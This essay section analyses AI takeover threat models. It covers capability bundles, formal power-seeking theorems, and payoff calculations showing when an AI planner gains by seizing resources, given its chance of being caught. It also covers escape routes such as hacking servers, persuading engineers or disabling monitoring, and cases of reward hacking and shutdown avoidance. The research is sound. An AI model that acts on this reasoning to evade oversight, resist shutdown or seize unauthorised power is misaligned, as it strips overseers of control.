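In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose basing policy on just three critical capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. They think "AGI" has too many meanings to be a good guide. They also expect abilities to arrive unevenly, with no clear moment when AI becomes general. In 2024, for example, models could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". AI might also automate large parts of the economy before it can fold clothes.

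The three capabilities fit the national security threats that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. Terrorists or hostile states could use cyberattacks and virology to do great damage, and autonomous AI research could lead to systems with further dangerous abilities. The list leaves out persuasion, strategic planning and situational awareness. These omissions matter more for takeover than for misuse, because in a takeover there is no human attacker to decide what to attack and when. Autonomous AI research would probably require long-range planning, but someone tracking only the three listed capabilities could miss a system that planned well and did research badly.

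Hendrycks and colleagues do not reject every general term. They keep "superintelligence", which they find much less vague than "AGI".

### Abilities that cause harm and abilities that direct it

Cyber-offence and weapons design can cause harm directly. Planning and situational awareness cause no harm by themselves, but they help a system decide when and how to use its other skills. Shevlane and colleagues make a similar distinction between offensive capabilities and those that would help a misaligned system evade oversight. Some abilities, such as deception, belong to both groups. Deception can be the harm itself, as in fraud, or it can hide preparations for something worse.

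A program that designs nerve agents has a harmful ability but nothing to direct it. Its user chooses the target, obtains the ingredients and decides when to strike. Shevlane and colleagues point out that users, hired workers or other AI systems can supply skills that a model lacks. The dangerous bundle therefore doesn't have to be inside the model. Let B be the abilities that a particular catastrophe requires, each at the necessary level. Let K be the abilities in the system's capability profile, and U the abilities it can draw on from elsewhere. The catastrophe is possible only if

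B ⊆ K ∪ U

which means that every required ability comes from the system or from its helpers.

In a misuse case, U includes everything the attacker knows and can do, so K may need to contain only one rare skill. In a takeover, people who would object to the plan will not knowingly help, so U shrinks to what the system can buy, steal or obtain by deceit. The same model could therefore complete the bundle for a terrorist but fall far short of what it would need to seize power by itself. U can also grow after a safety test, because a model might later use more advanced models as tools.

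The formula gives only a necessary condition, because a system with every relevant ability may have no opportunity to use them. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) includes opportunity in its conditions. It argues that a fast catastrophe requires an AI that is superintelligent for its setting, has enough knowledge, quickly turns both into control over something critical, and uses that control for catastrophic ends. Control includes permissions, access and authority. People can often withhold these from a system whose abilities they cannot remove, though a system that is good at hacking might obtain some of them anyway.

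### When every capability is needed and when one is enough

Carlsmith's definition requires a system to have every capability in the bundle. A system that outperforms humans at engineering but does not plan is not an APS system, and his argument about power-seeking does not apply to it. By contrast, each of the three capabilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' list is a reason for serious concern even without the other two.

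EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains how this difference affects probabilities. If a disaster D requires both C₁ and C₂, it can be no more likely than the less likely of the two. If either would cause it, D is at least as likely as the more likely of the two:

Both needed: P(D) ≤ min(P(C₁), P(C₂))

Either sufficient: P(D) ≥ max(P(C₁), P(C₂))

Suppose three capabilities each have a 50 per cent chance of appearing by some date. If they are independent, the chance that all three appear is 12.5 per cent, and the chance that at least one appears is 87.5 per cent. If they always appear together, both figures are 50 per cent. Real capabilities are probably somewhere in between, since Shevlane and colleagues expect results on dangerous capabilities to often correlate with a model's overall ability. Assuming independence would then understate the chance that a whole bundle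 appears and overstate the chance that at least one item on a list does.

Many cases mix the two forms. One example on the EA Forum is a disaster that happens if C₁ and C₂ are both true, or if C₃ is true. An AI might need planning and either hacking or persuasion to escape its developer's control. Planning would then be necessary, but hacking and persuasion could each substitute for the other.

It is easy to confuse a list of properties that are necessary for loss of control with a list of properties that contribute to it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies for evidence of eight properties: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralization (learning the wrong goal in training), persuasion, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), self-preservation, situational awareness and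 strategic deception. Several of these are tendencies more than capabilities. The paper describes the properties as necessary for loss of control in one place and as contributing to it in another.

The choice between those words affects the conclusion. Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious weaknesses. For situational awareness, most of the evidence is negative. If that property is necessary, the negative evidence counts against loss of control as a whole, at least for the models tested, which date from mid-2025 or earlier. If it only contributes, the other properties might make up for its absence. Uuk and colleagues say they did not model how the properties work together. They also warn that tests of situational awareness cannot easily separate self-knowledge from memorised text, so the negative finding is uncertain.

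### Why there may be no single threshold

In a footnote, Carlsmith says he has yet to hear a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists. A threshold is necessary if every dangerous system crosses it, and sufficient if only dangerous systems do. He deliberately leans towards a necessary threshold, even though this includes some weak systems.

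He doesn't argue for this doubt in detail, but the fact that one ability can substitute for another supports it. Suppose again that an AI could escape either by hacking its developer's servers or by persuading an engineer to help. A definition that required a minimum level of hacking skill would miss an AI that escaped by persuasion. A definition that required either strong hacking or strong persuasion would do better, but it would still miss an AI that was mediocre at both and escaped by combining them.

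A threshold can also go out of date. Carlsmith notes that the power a task brings can shift dramatically as society and technology change. If defenders patched most of the world's software, a level of hacking ability that was once enough to cause a catastrophe might no longer be enough. If companies handed control of their factories to AI systems that anyone could reach through the internet, less hacking ability might be needed.

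Someone could define the threshold as the complete set of capability profiles that would make a takeover possible under present conditions. That definition would be necessary and sufficient, but only because it again defines danger by its effect. A tester could not apply it without already knowing which profiles would make a takeover possible.

According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), there is no clear consensus on which capabilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, what smaller abilities make them up, or what levels would be critical. Even the thresholds companies set for AI research measure different things.

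A rough threshold can still be useful if people know whether it is likely to catch too much or too little. Regulators deciding when to start careful testing may prefer one that catches too much, because an unnecessary test does less harm than a missed danger. Someone who claims that a takeover is likely needs to show more than that AI will cross a threshold necessary for one, because AI could cross it without a takeover following.

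### Which capabilities support which premises

Capabilities also differ in which parts of the takeover argument they support. In the table, "direct" means an AI could use the capability itself in the way the premise describes, and "indirect" means the capability would help by producing something else. A dash means the capability gives the premise no support by itself.

| Capability | Capability premise | Motive premise | Correction premise | Success premise |
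|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Direct: advanced research brings power | — | Indirect: new versions may arrive faster than people can check them | Indirect: it may produce skills that the system lacks |
| Persuasion | Direct: it brings money and political support | — | Direct: the system may talk people out of shutting it down | Direct: it can recruit human helpers |
| Cyber offence | Direct: it gives access to money, data and computers | — | Direct: the system may disable monitoring or copy itself elsewhere | Direct: it can disrupt opponents' equipment |
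| Strategic planning | Direct: it brings power in business, politics and war | Direct: the system can work out that power would serve its goal | Direct: it can prepare for attempts to stop it | Direct: it can coordinate other skills and respond to opponents |

The capability premise is the easiest to restate without referring to general intelligence. Outstanding performance in any of the four rows could meet Carlsmith's condition of advanced capability, although a system would also need planning and strategic awareness to count as an APS system.

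Only strategic planning supports the motive premise. A system could be the world's best hacker, propagandist and AI researcher and still have no reason to seek power that nobody meant it to have, so even strong evidence of those three skills does not make the motive premise more likely. Planning alone isn't enough, because the system also needs an objective that power would serve and enough strategic awareness to recognise this.

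For the success premise, the table shows only that each capability would help. A system that broke into a country's power grid might shut the grid down for a week. But to keep control, the system would have to run the grid, or get people to run it, while engineers and soldiers tried to take it back.

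## Whether the motive to seek power needs generality or only long-range planning

Most of the support for the motive premise comes from instrumental convergence, which Omohundro set out in 2008 and Bostrom put into its best-known form in 2012. Bostrom argues that certain aims would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney observes that many if not all such aims are forms of power, since each makes an agent better able to get whatever it wants.

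The argument that agents have a motive to seek power rests on three assumptions narrower than general intelligence, though the phrase "intelligent agents" suggests a broader claim. The agent must have a goal about how the world turns out, plan far enough ahead to gain power and then use it, and have enough strategic awareness to recognise power as a means to that goal.

None of these assumptions requires a wide range of skills. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. After the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, the hiders began locking the ramp in their room beforehand. The agents could only play this game, yet they learned to seize resources and keep them from their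 opponents. Carlsmith, who discusses the case, cautions that it is unclear how much the agents planned. The case shows that a narrow system can behave as instrumental convergence predicts, but it is weaker evidence that such a system would work out for itself that power is useful.

Drexler describes the opposite case, a translation program with broad knowledge but no long-range goal. Knowing about sport, chemistry and human motives helps it translate texts that mention them. But its goal is only to translate the current sentence, and extra computing power next year would not help with that. So even very broad knowledge gives it no motive to seek power.

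### When acquiring a resource pays

A small calculation shows what the planning horizon contributes. Suppose a planner has H steps left, attempts one task at each step, and succeeds half the time. It can expect 0.5H successes. Alternatively, it can spend the first 3 steps acquiring a resource, such as more computing power, and then succeed 80 per cent of the time. Acquiring the resource pays when

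0.8(H − 3) > 0.5H, which means when H > 8

With 6 steps left, the planner would expect 2.4 successes with the resource and 3 without it. With 20 steps left, it would expect 13.6 with the resource and 10 without. The planner has the same goal and skill in both cases, and only the horizon differs.

Now suppose that people do not want the planner to have the resource. They catch it with probability q, and a planner they catch achieves nothing at all. The attempt then pays when

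(1 − q) × 0.8(H − 3) > 0.5H

| Steps left | Chance of getting caught below which the attempt pays |
|---|---|
| 8 | Never pays |
| 10 | About 11 per cent |
| 20 | About 26 per cent |
| 100 | About 36 per cent |
| No limit | 37.5 per cent |

If q is above 37.5 per cent, the attempt is not worthwhile at any horizon. A planner that is good at hacking or deception has a lower q, so it may act on an incentive that a less skilled planner with the same goal and horizon would not act on. The good behaviour of a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a more skilled one would behave.

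The result also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If a planner that gets caught loses only the 3 steps and then carries on as before, the attempt is worthwhile at H = 20 unless q is above about 71 per cent. The planner's success rate without the resource matters too. If it already succeeded 75 per cent of the time, seeking the resource would be worthwhile only with more than 48 steps, even with no chance of getting caught. If that chance were above 6.25 per cent, the attempt would not be worthwhile at any horizon. Developers could therefore weaken the incentive without shortening the horizon, for example by openly giving a system most of what it needs.

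### The power-seeking theorems

The calculation assumes that the resource helps. Instrumental convergence is a claim about how often power helps across many possible goals, and researchers have tried to prove versions of it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) want to answer critics who think people are merely projecting human ambition onto machines. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward that depends on its current state, and ask which actions are optimal under most possible ways of assigning rewards to states.

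Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads to one end state, and the right path leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three others. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, and it cares only about its average reward in the long run. If we assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states at random, the highest reward is on the right in 18 of the 24 possible assignments, so going right is optimal in three quarters of cases. If the left end state represents shutdown, the agent avoids shutdown in those cases, although none of the rewards was designed to make it value survival.

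The general proof relies on swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes the left path best, exchanging the reward on the left with one of those on the right makes the right path best. Every assignment that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, so the right path must be best at least half the time. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli use several such swaps to raise the bound from a half to three quarters for a small environment like this one. The tendency grows with the number of options that survival keeps open. In the video game *Pac-Man*, they suggest, perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

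Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can't control it. E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ sets how much the future counts, from 0 (only the next state matters) to almost 1 (distant states matter nearly as much as near ones). The fraction at the front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the lone end state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

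The effect of the discount rate γ directly supports the idea that a long horizon matters. When γ is 0, the agent compares only the states immediately to its left and right. If the rewards are random and independent, each state is equally likely to be better, so the agent goes right only half the time. A short-sighted agent therefore has no tendency to keep its options open on this map, while a far-sighted agent has a strong one.

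An agent can meet the conditions of these theorems without broad skills. For example, a perfect *Pac-Man* player may be useless at everything else. But it seeks power only within the maze. The theorems would apply to power over people only if the agent's environment included people and its actions could affect them.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their results concern optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, while real systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. In some environments, seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. The proofs also give equal weight to every way of assigning rewards, although developers try to choose a good one. The theorems cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at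 the expense of others.

### From useful power to catastrophic power-seeking

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that this leaves most of the work undone. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal realization:** power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
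- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they are likely to pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The takeover argument depends on catastrophic goal pursuit. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes catastrophic goal pursuit.

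He has three objections to the theorems. One is that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity. An agent might want to keep running to save the whales. Shutdown avoidance would help explain why people could not stop a system that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try.

Another objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, which the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. Either developers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same and would not value the network for its size. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent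 will want. The small example has the same weakness, because if the agent always valued the three end states on the right equally, they would act as one state, and the agent would go right only half the time.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that developers do not assign goals at random. He would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he is lucky not to be one, because his upbringing did not select his values at random. Carlsmith makes a similar point with an example he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts do not form a working car, but this is no reason to expect a particular car to break down. How far AI training resembles car manufacturing is an empirical question that the theorems do not address.

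The informal case for catastrophic goal pursuit is that training is unreliable enough to produce dangerous goals by accident. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head so it could not see them. Another learned to collect keys for their own sake instead of using them to open chests. But to support a takeover, an agent would have to care far too little about disempowering humanity, or care about something else enough to outweigh that concern. None of the known examples comes close to that, and many involve very simple systems.

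He also thinks language models understand people too well to make such crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, what it would do as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the trials. This is weak evidence, because a model can understand what people want without sharing their goal, and this one had no opportunity to act. It would be more useful to observe what agents do when they have tools and a real chance to break the rules.

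But if Thorstad is right about language models, generality may sometimes weaken the motive to seek power. A model trained on most areas of human knowledge may be less likely to learn a crude goal than a specialised planner trained to maximise one number. The specialist would have fewer skills for gaining power but might have a stronger motive to seek it. Restating the motive premise for narrower systems could therefore make it more plausible, even if the success premise became less plausible.

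In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher Dmitri Gallow challenges instrumental convergence at an earlier stage. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options but denies that this would lead them to disempower people. Taking over might even close options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. A tendency to preserve options is also weaker than a tendency to make them as secure as possible. Gallow concludes that nobody can show that agents will seek power in a troubling sense without assuming more about what they want.

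Gallow also warns against defining power in a way that makes the conclusion trivial. If "power" means being able to pursue one's ends without any drawback, then power is always useful, but we can't predict anything from that. Turner and colleagues' definition is not quite this empty, since a state can have high average power and still be useless for a particular goal. But their definition averages over goals and doesn't include control over other people.

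### Why the prospect of near-absolute power matters

Tarsney agrees that earlier theorems assume too much about agents' goals and surroundings, and he tries to preserve what is true in the idea that agents have a motive to seek power. His agents choose between branches of a decision tree. Each branch gives access to certain lotteries, which assign probabilities to the possible final outcomes. He assumes that the agents maximise expected utility and that their goals are random, meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance and every pattern of preferences is possible except indifference to everything.

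Branch A gives more power than branch B if A offers every lottery that B does and some others. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose A. If A extends the possibilities of B in every direction, the agent will choose A with probability 1. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can usually still do nothing, which leaves the world much as it would be if the agent had been destroyed. Surviving therefore only adds to what the agent can bring about.

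Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that for such choices no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally will choose the first option, while an agent that cares only about getting one outcome will choose the second, because it offers a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Determining which option gives more power therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

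This problem mostly disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery, so no agent in Tarsney's model could do better with anything else, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts behaviour best when agents have a good chance of near-absolute power. It predicts much less where strong rivals keep everyone far from absolute power and trying for more is risky.

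Removing general intelligence from the motive premise faces a serious problem if only a superintelligence could come close to absolute power over the world. The prediction that an agent will seek power would then be strongest for superintelligence and weak for more limited systems. But near-absolute power may be much easier to get when a goal concerns only a small part of the world. An agent that cared only about the files on one company's servers would have nearly all the power it could use if it controlled those servers, and skill at hacking might be enough to gain that control. Its motive to take the servers could be as strong as a superintelligence's motive to take the world, but the result would be a security breach, far less serious than a takeover of humanity.

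An agent can also gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and would each give way if anyone asked for something different, so each of them has absolute power over the order. He expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves open exactly when seeking power leads to disempowering others.

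### What would make a takeover attempt rational

Carlsmith has since set out what an AI would need before it could rationally try to take over the world. It must be able to plan, and planning must drive its behaviour in the situation. It must be consistent enough to carry a plan through. Its search for plans must include takeover plans, which requires strategic awareness. It must also care about some outcome in the world, over a horizon long enough for the takeover to succeed and the new power to be useful.

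Even then, its incentives have to favour the attempt. Carlsmith considers how satisfied the AI would be without a takeover, how much it would gain from one, how reluctant it is to do what the plan requires, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it would mind failing. Let B be the value to the AI of its best peaceful option, S the value of a successful takeover after subtracting for any reluctance, F the value of a failed attempt, and p the chance of success. If S is greater than F, the attempt is rational when

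pS + (1 − p)F > B, which means when p > (B − F) / (S − F)

Bostrom once described an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has done so. Suppose this AI is 99 per cent sure of its paperclip without a takeover and would be 99.99 per cent sure after one, and that a failed attempt would lead people to destroy the paperclip. It should try only if its chance of success is above about 99.01 per cent. Another AI could have exactly the same abilities but value a successful takeover 1,000 times as much as its best peaceful option, and give failure a value of zero. It should try if its chance of success is above 0.1 per cent.

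Carlsmith thinks the classic argument depends heavily on takeover being easy and possible by many routes. If success is almost certain, the AI can ignore what would happen if it failed, and even a slight gain is enough to motivate an attempt. If there are many routes, it can also avoid any that it is reluctant to take. A weaker AI might have to hack data centres and lie to people to take over, in which case training that made it reluctant to lie could be enough to stop it. Carlsmith and Tarsney start from different models, but both find that the case for power-seeking is strongest for an AI that is already close to overwhelming power.

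More modest power-seeking is easier to motivate. Carlsmith points out that few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI that could obtain extra computing time with little risk might do so without considering a takeover. Many takeover scenarios begin with systems that want only a little more freedom or a better chance of survival, although Carlsmith expects the systems in them to aim directly at takeover at some point. The motive premise is therefore much better supported for small, unauthorised gains than for control over humanity.

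### Short-horizon goals and bounded tasks

An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from taking over the world if a takeover would take longer than that. Carlsmith uses this example to show that the horizon an AI needs depends on how quickly it can gain power and use it. No single horizon is therefore safe for every system. A one-day horizon would rule out a month-long campaign, but it would leave plenty of time for a system that could copy itself to other servers in ten minutes.

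He considers the planning horizon a weak point in the classic arguments, which often assume that an AI will care about the whole future of the universe. Developers may well train AI to earn money over the next year, but that is a reason to expect a planning horizon of only about a year.

Drexler makes a related argument from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, it can be combined with a goal of limited scope and duration. A system with such a goal would only waste resources by pursuing aims that outlast the task. By training systems for efficiency, developers can therefore remove both this behaviour and any planning beyond the task. Drexler thinks practical tasks, including the development of new AI systems, are naturally bounded or easy to bound.

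Bounding a task removes the incentive to seek power only if the bound is short enough. The planner with 20 steps had a bounded task, but it still had enough time for the benefit of the resource to outweigh the effort of getting it. Drexler's argument applies to aims that outlast the task, but a year-long project leaves time for a great deal of power-seeking that is useful within the year. Developers also have commercial reasons to build systems with longer horizons. Carlsmith thinks planning agents are likely, mainly because they would be very useful for work such as selling products and running experiments, which requires choosing actions for their later results.

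Drexler expects Bostrom's five aims to appear across an economy of AI services as what he calls tropisms, the biological term for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. Companies keep software that works well, protect it from tampering and pay for research to improve it. The economy as a whole therefore tends towards survival, stable goals and better technology, even if no system plans for any of them. He compares attributing a will to such an economy with attributing one to an ecosystem. These trends could still cause harm, but they are not evidence that any particular system has a motive to resist shutdown.

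In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Cohen and colleagues proposed regulating long-term planning agents as a class. Such a rule fits the motive premise better than one about AGI would. It could cover a specialised planner with a dangerous incentive and leave out a translation program with encyclopaedic knowledge. It could also cover harmless systems, such as a program that plans a reservoir's water level over ten years. That program's model includes rainfall, turbines and electricity demand, but not the people who might switch it off.

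Regulators would also have to measure the planning horizon carefully. An agent might work in one-hour sessions, leaving notes for the next session each time, with every session serving a goal a year away. A rule based on session length would classify it as a short-term system. But the incentive to seek power depends on how far into the future the agent considers outcomes, which here is a year.

### Which sense of generality the motive needs

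The motive to seek power requires neither broad skills nor the ability to learn new ones. The planner in the calculation had only one task, and it had an incentive to seek power because it planned far ahead and a resource helped with that task. Breadth may still affect whether a system acts on the incentive, because a system with more skills has more ways to avoid detection and so faces less risk.

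Combination is much harder to remove, as it was from the definition of an APS system, but how much a system has to combine depends on what it seeks power over. An agent needs to understand little more than one company's servers and the people who run them to want control of those servers, but it needs a model that covers governments, armies and the economy to want control over humanity.

Broad knowledge may be the easiest part of this requirement to meet. Carlsmith notes that training on huge amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. Language models already encode the facts that money buys computing power and that people can switch computers off. It remains uncertain whether developers will build systems that use such knowledge to plan over long periods for goals that unauthorised power would help them achieve.

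## AI research automation as a source of missing capabilities

An AI system may be unable to take over because it lacks a necessary ability. It might write excellent software but fail to persuade anyone, or fail to understand how power would help it. Skill at AI research could make such a gap temporary, because a system with that skill can help build another that is able to persuade, hack or strategise, even if it can't do these things itself.

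A list of things that AI can't yet do is less reassuring if AI is good at AI research, because that research could supply the missing abilities. This argument assumes less than Good's intelligence explosion, in which each improvement leads to the next. It only requires research to supply the missing abilities once.

### PASTA and research without a self-improving agent

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA. PASTA is AI, whether one system or a collection, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He wanted to avoid the debate over AGI because he thought something narrower could change the world just as much.

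Holden Karnofsky imagines developers building PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", by training separate systems to write papers, criticise blueprints and design manufacturing processes. Other systems would check papers for errors, and "manager" systems would allocate the work. The supply of human minds limits innovation today. PASTA could remove that limit by copying itself and finding cheaper ways to make more copies.

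PASTA could invent dangerous technologies, such as bioweapons or robot armies, which people might then use. It might also have objectives of its own. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a system learns in training that it tends to succeed when it gains control of more electric power, so it starts to pursue electric power for its own sake. Its developers notice this only once the system is powerful.

PASTA is narrower than AGI because it could be useless at law or nursing. But it covers all of science, which makes it much broader than a system that only automates AI research. Karnofsky also expects that some of the systems might learn from textbooks as a student does, which would make them general in their ability to learn.

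Drexler's version stays closer to AI research. It divides the work into loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, creating benchmarks and designing chips, and argues that none of them requires competence at everything. Developers can automate these tasks one at a time, while people move from building systems to describing what they want and judging the results. AI then improves AI without any system modifying itself. Packing all this work into one self-modifying agent would be harder, with no compensating gain in performance. In Drexler's account, automated research can produce agents but doesn't need them to run.

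Karnofsky therefore worries partly about the goals the research system itself might have. Drexler is more concerned with what people might build with it, and he accepts that automated research could help someone create a dangerous AGI agent.

### Why AI research might come first

The argument depends on AI becoming good at AI research before it acquires the abilities it still lacks. Drexler points out that the classic takeover story follows this order, since the machine in it must be able to improve AI before it has the superhuman skills to seize control. He expects developers with such a machine to use it first to speed up their ordinary research.

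AI research also suits automation in some ways. Much of it happens on computers, and many experiments produce a score that a program can check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments of this kind in which AI agents beat human experts, including one on training small language models. Another test, CORE-Bench, measures whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve fifteen months later.

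Some dangerous abilities, however, have emerged without automated research. AI agents were behind several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026, while humans were still in charge of AI research. Automated research might make AI better at hacking, but the argument that it will supply missing capabilities matters more for abilities that are still weak.

### Whether research judgement is a general ability

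Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on, what would count as an answer and when to give up. They often call this "taste". If taste depends on broad knowledge and on combining ideas from different fields, AI might not master research much before it reaches general intelligence.

Kirgis and colleagues tested this with the research questions from two unpublished papers. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and asked original authors to grade the result as if reviewing for a leading conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

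The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the human authors, but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. When AI reviewers criticised the basic research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

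A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The sample is still very small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Stronger models are already available. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving a known score. If most of it comes from improving known scores, poor judgement may not hold AI back much.

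Judgement appears to be improving. According to a summary of Anthropic's findings by gentic.news, the company's best model chose a better next step in research sessions than the human 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But choosing a good next step is easier than running a whole project, as the agents that began with good hypotheses showed.

AI might also automate nearly all of research and still need people for the rest. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, called this the weakest point in his own argument, and asked what would happen if AI could do only 99 per cent of the work. A simple calculation gives an upper limit. Suppose the tasks in a project follow one another, AI does a share s of the work instantly, and people do the rest at their old pace. The project then speeds up by a factor of

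1 / (1 − s)

| Share of the work that AI does | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 times |
| 99 per cent | 100 times |

So AI could speed up research enormously without having any taste. People would still take part in every project, though, and if they chose what to build, they would have a chance to refuse. At the highest speed in the table, they would have to make 100 times as many of these decisions each year.

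Drexler's own definitions make it harder to claim that AI research is a narrow ability. He equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and writes in his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), "Automated service development is general intelligence". If he is right, an argument restated in terms of "AI research" instead of "general intelligence" no longer assumes breadth but still assumes an ability to learn. The restatement is still useful because that ability can belong to a company's whole research process, including its staff and many specialised systems. An evaluator who tested each system separately might find none that could learn new skills.

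### How much AI research AI does now

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of the company's AI research its Claude models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. It had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

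Anthropic based the figures on its own internal records, such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The index also doesn't measure how much faster research becomes when Claude leads it. The 26% could include many routine tasks and few of the most important decisions.

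METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since studied the pace of progress at Anthropic more directly, examining internal data and interviewing staff over about 11 weeks ending in late October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Human researchers remained in control and mostly used AI as an assistant.

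This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements, and that the estimate concerns "well specified tasks". AI already does best on such tasks, so the estimate is little evidence about its research taste. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

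Anthropic's earlier estimate was more cautious. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the safety report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR could also include newer models that Anthropic had not released, which strengthened the case that progress had accelerated.

Staff estimates suggest a much larger effect. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This can't be compared directly with the figure of 1.9, because AI was already helping before October 2025. Staff may also overestimate the benefit, or progress may be limited by something other than their own work, such as computing power. In May 2026, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and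 question framing, and warned that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

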